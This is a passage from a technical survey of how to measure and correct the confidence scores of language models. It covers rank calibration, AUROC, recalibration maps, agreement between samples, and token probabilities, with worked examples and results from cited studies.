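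### When a ranking can become a probability

Rank calibration is closely related to ordinary calibration when answers are either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if an uncertainty score's RCE is 0, exactly one strictly decreasing map turns it into a calibrated confidence. They also prove that any strictly decreasing transformation of a calibrated confidence is a rank-calibrated uncertainty.

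The map in the first part is the regression function. Among answers with uncertainty u, a share reg(u) is correct, so assigning them all confidence reg(u) makes the system calibrated. This works for any score if the map may reorder the answers. If the score is rank-calibrated, the map doesn't need to reorder them. In the four-bin example, a calibrated map must assign confidence 0.4 to the second bin and 0.6 to the third, which reverses their order, so no decreasing map can be calibrated.

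Applying a strictly increasing formula, such as any of Zhao's four, also leaves RCE unchanged. RCE therefore measures a property of the log-probabilities, whereas the four ECE values depended mostly on the choice of formula.

A low RCE doesn't imply a low ECE, or the reverse. Proposition 1 shows that a confidence score can have any combination of RCE and ECE values above 0 and up to 0.5. One construction in the proof spreads the confidences evenly over a short interval while accuracy stays constant. If confidences run from 0.49 to 0.51 and accuracy is 0.51 everywhere, the ECE is only 0.01, but the RCE is 0.5 because higher confidence never means higher accuracy. Conversely, the earlier score B, which gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, has an RCE of 0 but an ECE of 0.374.

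### The case against thresholded AUROC

AUROC also works on any scale, but Huang and colleagues object mainly to the cutoff it needs when correctness is a matter of degree. RCE needs no cutoff because it uses the correctness grades directly. On TriviaQA, as described above, moving AUROC's cutoff alone turned the worst of their scores into the best. The problem is greater on Meadow, a set of 1,000 research abstracts for which GPT-3.5 had to write titles. Most of its titles partly matched the real ones, so any cutoff between correct and incorrect is arbitrary.

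This objection hardly applies to GSM8K or MATH, where answers are either right or wrong. RCE also inherits the errors of poor graders, because it takes the grader's output as given. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that word-overlap measures disagreed substantially with each other and with a language model acting as judge, and that a well-chosen grader could move a particular uncertainty method into the top three. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) analyses grading errors that correlate with the score, for example because both depend on response length.

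In the experiments, GPT-3.5's negative log-probability had an RCE of 0.038 on TriviaQA when answers were graded by word overlap. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups, had an RCE of 0.059, and stated confidence had an RCE of 0.181. But the order varied between models. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, negative log-probability had an RCE of 0.034 for GPT-3.5 and 0.167 for Llama-2-7b-chat. A score based on the similarity of sampled answers did much better for the Llama model, at 0.053.

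### Where rank calibration misleads

RCE depends only on the order of the accuracies, not on the distances between them. If the four bins have accuracies of 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, accuracy falls from each bin to the next, so the estimated RCE is 0. But the score barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones: if each answer gets its bin's score, the AUROC is 0.51. The bins with accuracies of 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 have a worse RCE, 1/6, but a far better AUROC, 0.78, so the second score is the better choice for withholding doubtful answers.

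A score can also separate right from wrong answers perfectly and still have a high RCE. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly, every wrong answer is more uncertain than every correct one, and no two answers tie. The AUROC is 1, but the RCE is 0.97²/2 + 0.03²/2 = 0.47, almost as bad as the 0.5 for an untied score that carries no information. This happens because accuracy stays at 100% over most of the range while uncertainty keeps rising, and RCE counts that flat stretch as error. Current models answer nearly all questions in the older benchmarks correctly, so a good score should produce long flat stretches there.

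Tied scores can also distort the binned estimate of RCE. If every answer has the same score, both shares in the definition are 1, so the RCE is 0, but the binned estimate is about 0.5. All bins have the same mean uncertainty, so the second share is always 1, while chance differences in accuracy spread the first share evenly between 0 and 1. Heavy ties could explain why GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an estimated RCE of 0.487 on Natural Questions.

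The RCE estimate also shrinks as the test set grows. For negative log-probability on TriviaQA, it was 0.061 with a fifth of the data and 0.038 with all 11,322 questions. Huang and colleagues call the results fairly stable and acknowledge that they did not analyse the estimator's statistical properties thoroughly. But that drop is larger than many of the differences between scores, so RCE values from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

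### Learning a map from score to probability

Researchers can learn a formula from answers they have already marked right or wrong, instead of choosing one in advance. The three common methods differ mainly in what they assume about the relation between score and accuracy.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives it as

p = 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)),

where s is the score and the fitting procedure chooses A and B to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. The method assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), change in a straight line with the score. If the score is already between 0 and 1, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) recommends converting it to log-odds first, so that the curve can leave a calibrated confidence unchanged. Platt scaling preserves the ranking, unless the fitted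 curve is flat or slopes the wrong way.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a better score never means lower accuracy. The algorithm goes through the answers in order of score. Whenever one group is less accurate than the group scored below it, the algorithm merges the two and assigns the merged group its overall accuracy. The resulting step function never reverses the order of two answers, but it can create ties.

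Histogram binning groups answers into bins by score and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. It assumes that accuracy is roughly constant within a bin, but not that accuracy rises or falls with the score across bins. It can therefore rank a lower-scoring bin above a higher-scoring one.

The next table applies the three methods to the earlier example, with ten answers per bin and uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

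| Uncertainty | Accuracy | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC on these answers | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores and smooths over the reversal between the two middle bins. Isotonic regression merges those bins, and histogram binning swaps their order. Isotonic regression can lower RCE because it can create ties, and here merging the bins lowers RCE from 1/6 to 0. Huang and colleagues write that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can improve rank calibration because monotone maps leave RCE unchanged, but that is true only of strictly monotone maps. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025) point out in *Assessing Monotone Dependence* that such merging can also raise AUROC.

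Huang and colleagues recommend histogram binning, which they fitted on half of GPT-3.5's TriviaQA responses and tested on the other half. With one of their graders, the rank-calibration error (RCE) of semantic entropy fell from 0.209 to 0.047.

#### Why the data must be held out

The improvements in the table may not be real. With ten answers in each bin, the difference between accuracies of 0.4 and 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.22, so the reversal may well be due to chance. If it is, histogram binning has fitted noise and will rank new answers worse than the original score did. With one answer per bin, it assigns 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, but this perfect result on the answers used for fitting is no evidence that it will work on new ones.

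Researchers therefore test a map on answers that weren't used to fit it. When labelled answers are scarce, they can use cross-fitting. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* divides the answers into ten parts with about the same share of correct answers in each, fits the map on nine and applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until every answer has a probability from a map fitted without it. The paper likewise selects the lowest cutoff that reaches the target accuracy on nine parts and measures coverage on the tenth. Testing on held-out answers from one benchmark doesn't establish whether the map works on another.

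The flexible recalibration methods need more data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to correcting the confidences of a model that chooses among fixed options, uses at least ten answers per bin for histogram binning. Its isotonic regression has no such minimum, so a few unusual answers can determine a step in the fitted curve.

#### How well the maps work

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted all three maps to the stated confidence of small models, using half the answers for fitting and half for testing. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ECE was 0.568 before correction. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008, isotonic regression to 0.075 and histogram binning to 0.147. In the other three combinations of model and question set, Platt scaling gave an ECE of at most 0.036. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, histogram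 binning raised the ECE from 0.176 to 0.232.

The comparison also included temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one constant. It left an ECE of 0.302 on PopQA. Dividing the log-odds moves a confidence towards 0.5 but never past it, so this method can't correct a model whose confidence is 90% when it is right 20% of the time. Platt scaling can correct such a model because its second parameter shifts the whole curve.

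However, an ECE of 0.008 doesn't prove that stated confidence is useful. If stated confidence is unrelated to correctness, Platt scaling fits a nearly flat curve and assigns every answer a probability close to the average accuracy, as with the earlier score A. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a calibration map by how much it improves, on test data, the Brier score, which reflects separation as well as calibration. In nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, smooth curves beat binning methods.

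The choice of map from score to probability seems to matter much less with enough labelled answers. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) replaced Platt scaling with either of the other two methods, and the ECE changed by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A calibration map isn't always necessary. Madrid-García and colleagues report that GPT-6 Luna's probabilities on the 172 rheumatology questions were too low. On the Spanish version, a cutoff of 0.90 withheld 37 answers, only three of which were wrong. A map could raise the probabilities, but lowering the cutoff would also let many correct answers through, and the user would have to estimate only one number from the few errors available.

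#### Checking the corrected probabilities

Once a map has converted the scores to probabilities, ECE is meaningful again but still hard to estimate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) cites a proof that no method can accurately estimate a squared version of ECE for every relation between confidence and accuracy, however large the sample. If confidences can take any value around 0.5, every method has an average error of at least 0.125 on some data.

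RankECE is a proposed substitute for expected calibration error (ECE) that doesn't need bins. It sorts the n answers by confidence, takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer, multiplies the differences of neighbouring answers, and divides the sum of these products by n. Neighbours have almost the same confidence and therefore usually the same miscalibration. Their random errors are independent and cancel on average, which leaves the squared gap between accuracy and confidence.

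In the earlier set of 100 answers, half had confidence near 0.52 and accuracy 0.30, and half had confidence near 0.58 and accuracy 0.80. With ten bins, the set's ECE was 0. Its expected rankECE is about 0.047, and the square root of that, 0.22, is the true gap between confidence and accuracy in both groups. RankECE can miss miscalibration that changes direction rapidly from one answer to the next, but it can't overstate the squared ECE on average. Despite its name, it has little to do with rank calibration. It requires probabilities, and Zhao's four formulas would give it four different values.

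### Rank correlation and Cliff's delta

Many papers on reasoning report neither AUROC nor ECE but a correlation between score and correctness. Spearman's correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the score, but it does depend on the model's accuracy. If a share φ of the answers is correct and no two scores tie,

Spearman = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3φ(1 − φ)).

Zhao reports no AUROC for the log-probability scores. With a correlation of 0.166 and an accuracy of 63%, the formula implies an AUROC of about 0.60, which is a weak signal.

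The second factor is at most 0.87, even for a perfect score, and it shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%. The highest possible correlation is 0.38 at 95% accuracy and 0.17 at 99%, so the same correlation of 0.166 would be close to the maximum for a model with 99% accuracy. Walz and colleagues call this the attainability problem. Correlations from models with different accuracies therefore can't be compared, and a paper that uses correlation as its only measure of a score should at least report the model's accuracy too.

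Cliff's delta doesn't have this problem. Like AUROC, it compares every correct answer with every incorrect one:

delta = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher − pairs in which it scores lower) / all pairs.

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a score that carries no information, and converts directly:

AUROC = (delta + 1)/2.

For example, six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. If the correct answer has the higher score in 15 pairs and the lower score in six, and three pairs tie, delta is (15 − 6)/24 = 0.375 and AUROC is 0.6875. A delta of 0.2 is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.6, although 0.6 looks more impressive.

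For a score with two values, such as a yes/no test of faithfulness, delta is the share of correct answers with the higher value minus the share of incorrect answers with that value. If 80% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones pass a test, delta is 0.3, which converts to an AUROC of 0.65. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses this identity for a score that depends on whether the model reproduces its initial answer.

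*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* calls AUROC the "probability of superiority" and labels 0.56 small, 0.64 medium and 0.71 large. These labels are meant for comparing groups in research. If there are no ties, an AUROC of 0.71 means that a wrong answer outscores a right one in 29% of pairs, which may be far too often for someone deciding which answers to trust.

### A successor to rank calibration

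*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) lists RCE among the metrics in use, and *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) applied it to medical reports. Walz and colleagues pose the most direct challenge. They reanalysed Huang and colleagues' data with their own measure, the coefficient of monotone association (CMA).

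CMA is a rank correlation, rescaled so that a perfect score gets 1 and a random score gets 0.5. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, CMA equals AUROC. When correctness is a continuous grade, CMA is a weighted average of the AUROCs for every possible cutoff between right and wrong. A cutoff with a share α of the responses below it has weight 6α(1 − α), so cutoffs near the median grade count most. CMA therefore avoids the need to choose an arbitrary cutoff, which was the main argument for using RCE.

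RCE and CMA can rank the same scores differently. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, negative log-probability had the lower RCE (0.038 against 0.059 for semantic entropy), but semantic entropy had the higher CMA (0.791 against 0.783). The difference in CMA is small, though statistically significant at the 1% level.

More worryingly, scores from different experiments can have nearly the same RCE even when one is much more informative than the other. With the same type of grading, negative log-probability for Llama-2-7b on Natural Questions had an RCE of 0.147, and the score based on the spread of sampled answers for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA had an RCE of 0.151. The first had a CMA of 0.528, barely better than chance, while the second had a CMA of 0.749, which is quite informative.

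Walz and colleagues conclude that CMA is easier to interpret, and for most purposes they are right. RCE is still useful for detecting reversals, such as a group of more confident answers that is worse than a less confident group, but a low RCE doesn't show that a score predicts correctness.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do correct answers tend to outscore incorrect ones? | AUROC or Cliff's delta | Pooling easy and hard questions can inflate both |
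| Do better free-text answers get better scores? | CMA | Depends on the grader |
| Which of several answers to one question should the system return? | AUROC within each question | Needs several responses per question |
| Can a user take the score as a probability? | ECE or rankECE, with the Brier score | Only for scores meant as probabilities |
| Does accuracy ever rise as the score gets worse? | Indication diagram, RCE | RCE can be 0 for a useless score and high for a perfect one |
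| How good are the probabilities after correction? | Brier score after Platt scaling, on held-out answers | Holds only for similar questions |
| Where should a user set the cutoff? | Coverage and selective accuracy on held-out answers | Few errors make the cutoff unreliable |

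## Confidence in the final answer

A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer can ask the model to state its confidence, rerun the question several times, or read the token probabilities. These scores are affected in different ways when the model writes a reasoning trace before answering.

### Stated confidence

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models, trained to write long traces, with ordinary chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They prompted each model to work out an answer, assess how sure it was, and then choose one of ten confidence labels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (search queries with one clear answer), and two parts each of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA,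 both difficult multiple-choice exams.

"Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence" reports that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. A comparison counted as a win only if the reasoning model did better on every measure used, including AUROC. Six of the comparisons are almost certainly duplicates, because QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3 are different models, yet their accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC are identical to three decimals on all six datasets. The shared row seems to belong to QwQ, since Qwen3's thinking mode got 74.2% of TriviaQA right in two further tests, not the 76.8% in that row. Counting the row once leaves 27 wins in 30 comparisons. The count also ignores ECE on the multiple-choice datasets, and including it would remove one more win.

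These corrections don't change the overall result, and better accuracy doesn't explain it. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The gain in calibration is better supported than the gain in discrimination. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5, but their AUROCs were close, at 0.782 and 0.769. When Yoon and colleagues redrew the 1,000 questions five times, AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the difference between the models could be due to chance. The reasoning model had the lower ECE because it used more of the confidence scale. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% or 95% bin, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely, though it rarely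 gave a confidence below 55%.

The results also depend on the format of the confidence. When the prompt asked for a plain number instead of a label, all four reasoning models in that test had a higher AUROC than their counterparts on both TriviaQA and NonambigQA, but three of the four now also had a higher ECE on NonambigQA. So R1-Distill's main advantage was in calibration with labels and in discrimination with plain numbers.

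#### What the trace contributes

To test whether the trace itself improves the confidence estimates, Yoon and colleagues cut traces off at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of their tokens, and made the model give its answer and confidence at each point. They used the two factual sets, where stopping early hardly affects accuracy. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as the trace grew. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no trace. For R1-Distill on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.689 without a trace and 0.782 with the full one.

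They also had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill's traces and gave the edited versions back to the model. One edit removed backtracking and rejected alternatives, leaving only the text that supported the final answer. Another removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe".

| Trace on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
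| Without hedging phrases | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without backtracking and alternatives | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the backtracking hurt calibration the most, even though accuracy stayed the same. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives is what improves calibration. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that stated confidence responds to doubts in the trace. The edit deleted every reason to doubt the answer, so it is unsurprising that the model became overconfident when given the edited trace. A trace that never contained any doubts might have a different effect. In a more convincing second experiment, ordinary models given three examples of long, self-correcting traces improved on every measure on both factual datasets. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

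Removing the hedging phrases worsened ECE but improved AUROC. The model then almost always gave a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and most answers at 95% were right while most at 65% were wrong.

#### How answer options inflate AUROC

The ordinary model had a higher AUROC than the reasoning model in three comparisons, all on multiple-choice sets. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the answer options. An ordinary model tends to report 95% confidence when the answer it works out is listed, and to pick the closest option and report 85% when it isn't. If the baker problem came with the options 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16, a model that miscalculated and got 7 would have evidence of an error because 7 isn't listed. It wouldn't have that evidence if the question were open-ended.

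Having answer options can raise AUROC a lot. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 80 answers, 72 of them right, and 85% confidence in 20 answers, 4 of them right. Its AUROC is 0.81, although it uses only two confidence values and its 85% answers are right one time in five. On open questions, the same model might state 95% confidence in every answer, for an AUROC of 0.5. Yoon and colleagues call the advantage from options unearned. That seems harsh if the real task also has options, but AUROC on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to AUROC on open questions.

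#### Does more reasoning make models overconfident?

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They describe reasoning models as typically overconfident, and more so with deeper reasoning. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Every model was more than 90% accurate and looked well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older exam sets. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once. No model reached 40% accuracy on it, and calibration was poor.

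Mei and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation close to −1 for three of the models and −0.69 for Claude, which was the best calibrated overall. Each correlation is based on only five question sets, so the exact values mean little. A model whose confidence barely changes between question sets would show this pattern. For example, a model that always gives 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.02 on a set where it is 92% accurate and 0.50 on a set where it is 40% accurate.

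Mei and colleagues ran Claude and o3-mini with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. More reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average, but the results varied by benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

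They then looked only at questions the model had answered wrongly at every level. On these, more reasoning raised ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals mean confidence, and the increase means the models became more confident in their wrong answers. That is a real drawback, but confidence in the right answers may have risen by as much or more, in which case discrimination would not have suffered. Mei and colleagues report no AUROC, so this can't be checked from their data.

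They also gave the trace to the model in a new session and told it to find flaws. In one example, a model had answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year is 1969. In the new session, the model wrote that the trace relied on guesses from the artists' biographies, and it lowered the confidence to 20%. Across the harder sets, this review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude.

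Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) separated two stages of training in *Thinking Out Loud*. Developers first fine-tune an ordinary model on long traces from a stronger model, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good final answers. The table shows results for three 32-billion-parameter models on 150 LiveBench logic puzzles, each run five times.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Precision-recall area for errors | The same area for a useless score |
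|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 42.7% | 0.472 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.573 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (fine-tuned on traces) | 73.3% | 0.152 | 0.777 | 0.476 | 0.267 |
| Skywork (reinforcement learning added) | 84.7% | 0.074 | 0.876 | 0.387 | 0.153 |

Calibration improved at both stages, and also in competition mathematics and science. On these puzzles, errors also became easier to separate from correct answers. AUROC, which doesn't fall just because errors get rarer, rose from 0.556 to 0.876. Zeng and colleagues' warning that the remaining errors become harder to separate therefore isn't justified here. They base it on the falling area in the fifth column, which measures how well a user can find errors by checking answers from the least confident upwards. The area averages the share of wrong answers among those checked so far, so a useless score gets roughly the model's error rate. As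 models improve and errors get rarer, the area can fall even if the score gets better. Qwen2.5 beat a useless score by only 0.06, and Skywork by 0.23.

Their results on factual questions are more worrying. On SimpleQA, the ECE of the 32-billion-parameter models rose from 0.623 to 0.702 after fine-tuning and fell back to 0.624 after reinforcement learning, while AUROC stayed at about 0.61. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual set, the ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 questions, while the two reasoning models declined 76 and 63 and were not much more accurate. Declining is also a way to express low confidence, but the calibration figures cover only the questions a model attempted.

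Most of the conflict between these studies arises because they make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues ask whether reasoning models are well calibrated in absolute terms. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still be poorly calibrated. In Zeng and colleagues' data, DeepSeek R1 had a poor ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA, but the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 was worse, at 0.515.

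Differences between the tasks explain much of the remaining disagreement. Deeper reasoning helps calibration where it also helps accuracy, as on GPQA. If a model never learned a fact, a longer trace can add arguments for a guess but can't supply the fact. Consistent with this, calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait," to finished traces to force more reasoning. The way confidence was measured also matters. Mei and colleagues asked for plain numbers, the format in which the reasoning models' ECE advantage on NonambigQA mostly vanished. There is no need to assume that commercial and open models behave differently.

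The newest model that Mei and colleagues tested came out in February 2025, so their figures may not apply to current frontier models. GPT-6 Sol's ECE of 0.074 on the rheumatology cases is more recent, but 52 cases in one specialty can't show how well calibrated the model is in general.

#### Why high confidence is hard to train away

Small open models still state high confidence in most of their answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, reports ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a mathematics training set. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and most wrong answers also got high confidence. On eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 59.3%, an ECE of 0.344 and an AUROC of 0.719. On eight general benchmarks, its ECE was 0.469 and its AUROC 0.657.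 Training that rewarded only correctness raised its mathematics accuracy to 64.2% but lowered the ECE only to 0.315.

The obvious remedy is to reward good confidence too. One method, RLCR, gives each response the reward z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce values that the model already produces. If the model gives confidence value i with probability πᵢ, and that value earns an average reward uᵢ, the push towards it is

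πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward over all values).

Suppose a kind of answer is right 20% of the time, and the model gives it a confidence of 0.95 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 0.2 in the other one. The confidence part of the reward averages −0.16 for 0.2 and −0.72 for 0.95, so 0.2 is much better. But the push towards 0.2 is only 0.0006, because the model rarely gives that value. If it gave both values equally often, the push would be 0.14, about 250 times stronger.

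In the paper's mathematics benchmarks, RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 and cut its ECE from 0.344 to 0.145. The paper's further claim that AUROC fails to increase under RLCR describes a curve from the training run, and these results show that it doesn't hold in general. Still, the trained model didn't lower its confidence nearly enough on hard problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

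The proposed fix is to fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidences before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that response, scored as 1 or 0. If the model's success rate on the baker problem is 0.6, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. After this step, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.863 and an ECE of 0.086 in mathematics. Overconfidence in these models therefore seems to be partly a tendency to state high numbers, and training can reduce it.

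### Agreement between samples

An agreement score depends only on how many samples share the most common answer, not on the numbers a model writes. Researchers have also tried to use the information in the other answers.

An early comparison, *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), tested three measures: the size of the largest group, the number of groups, and a pairwise comparison of the largest group with each of the others. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) added two more, one based on entropy and one on the gap in frequency between the two most common answers. The table applies all five measures to two cases of ten runs each on the baker problem. In the first case, seven runs give 8, two give 7 and one gives 6; in the second, seven give 8 and three give 7. Here n is the number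 of samples, k is the number of different answers, n₁, n₂ and so on are the group sizes from largest to smallest, and pᵢ = nᵢ/n.

| Measure | Formula | Split 7, 2, 1 | Split 7, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (size of the largest group) | n₁/n | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gap between first and second | (n₁ − n₂)/n | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | 1 + (Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)/ln k | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Number of groups | 1 − k/n | 0.70 | 0.80 |
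| Pairwise comparison | product of n₁/(n₁ + nⱼ) over the other groups | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The measures rank the two cases differently. The gap and the entropy measure rate the first case as safer because its runner-up is weaker, while the number of groups and the pairwise comparison rate the second as safer because it has fewer rival answers. When all samples give the same answer, the entropy formula divides zero by zero, so the user has to set the score to 1.

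Wang, Song and colleagues drew 16 samples per question from open models of the Mistral family and grouped them by answer. They measured confidence by the size of the largest group, the number of groups, or a pairwise comparison of groups. On GSM8K, these measures gave the instruction-tuned Mixtral Brier scores of 0.086, 0.092 and 0.096 respectively, where lower is better. Its average token probability scored 0.252. P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true, scored 0.198. Counting groups worked badly on MathQA, a multiple-choice set. With five options, 16 samples can form at most five groups, so the confidence score can't fall below 0.69 however much the samples disagree.

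Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question from eleven models on nine datasets covering mathematics, multi-hop questions, planning and family relations. For GPT-4, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.119 with agreement, 0.116 with entropy and 0.114 with the gap, compared with 0.154 for confidence stated in words and 0.181 for confidence stated as a percentage. For Codex, an older OpenAI model, agreement did best at 0.151, against 0.179 for the best alternative. The choice among the three measures mattered much less than sampling repeatedly.

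Brier scores combine calibration and separation, and some of the measures compared with agreement were weak. A constant confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 on any set. For LLaMA-7B, average token probability scored 0.474, far worse than that constant, while agreement scored 0.232, only slightly better. For small models, much of agreement's advantage therefore comes from avoiding extreme overconfidence. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, there is also direct evidence of better separation. Lyu and colleagues chose a cutoff for each score on separate data and used it to sort right answers from wrong ones. They compared the results by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, the sampling measures had more than twice the macro-F1 of stated confidence.

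Most users need fewer than forty samples. In tests with GPT-3.5, the Brier score usually stopped improving after 15 to 20 samples, and three to five were already much better than one. Agreement also became better calibrated when larger models wrote a trace before the answer. Instruction tuning made calibration worse, raising the Brier score of agreement from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral-7B and from 0.202 to 0.239 for Olmo-7B. Further training on human preferences raised Olmo's score to 0.268. A possible reason is that this training makes a model's responses more alike, whether or not they are right.

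#### Why a repeated error defeats agreement

As the number of samples grows, the agreement score approaches the probability that the model gives its most common answer, not the probability that this answer is correct. The two match only if the model's errors are scattered. Random arithmetic errors usually are, because one run may calculate 36 − 20 as 14 and the next as 15, so no single wrong answer is common. But if the model misreads "half of what remains" in the same way nine times out of ten, the wrong answer gets an agreement score of about 0.9, and more samples only make that estimate more precise. A missing fact or a common misconception can have the same effect.

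Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, discuss a TriviaQA question asking for Walter Matthau's first film. The right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and in 1 of 20 in another. They count this in favour of sampling, because even a rare dissenting answer is a warning. But if the other 19 samples in the second test had all named the same wrong film, that film would have had an agreement score of 0.95. Taking fewer samples uses less compute but makes such errors harder to notice. If the right answer appears only once in 20 samples on average, five samples will miss it 77% of the time.

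Choosing another measure from the table doesn't fix this, because all five are computed from the same group sizes and reach or nearly reach their maximum when every sample repeats the same error.

### Token probabilities

Measuring confidence with token probabilities takes only one response, but a reasoning trace changes what those probabilities measure. Suppose the baker trace has reached "That leaves 14 − 7 = 7 rolls. Final answer:". The next token is almost certain to be 7, because the trace has already given that answer. The high probability shows only that the final answer matches the trace, which may itself be wrong.

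The rule for combining probabilities shows where the uncertainty went. For a question x, an answer a and a trace r,

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | r, x),

where the sum runs over all the traces the model could write. Suppose 70% of the traces lead to 8, 20% to 7 and 10% to 6, and each trace makes its own answer 99% certain. Every response then gets an answer-token probability of 0.99, including the 30% that are wrong, and the AUROC is 0.5. The model is still uncertain about the question, but that uncertainty now lies in which trace it happens to write. Sampling several traces recovers it, because the share of samples that end in 8 estimates P(8 | x). Agreement therefore measures something that the answer tokens of a single response no longer contain.

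Cheng and colleagues measured this effect with and without a reasoning trace on three multiple-choice sets. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 67.4% to 87.9% when it reasoned first. The entropy of its probabilities over the options fell by 93%, and the AUROC of the answer-token probability fell from 0.782 to 0.702. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones when there was no trace, but both had similarly high probabilities after reasoning.

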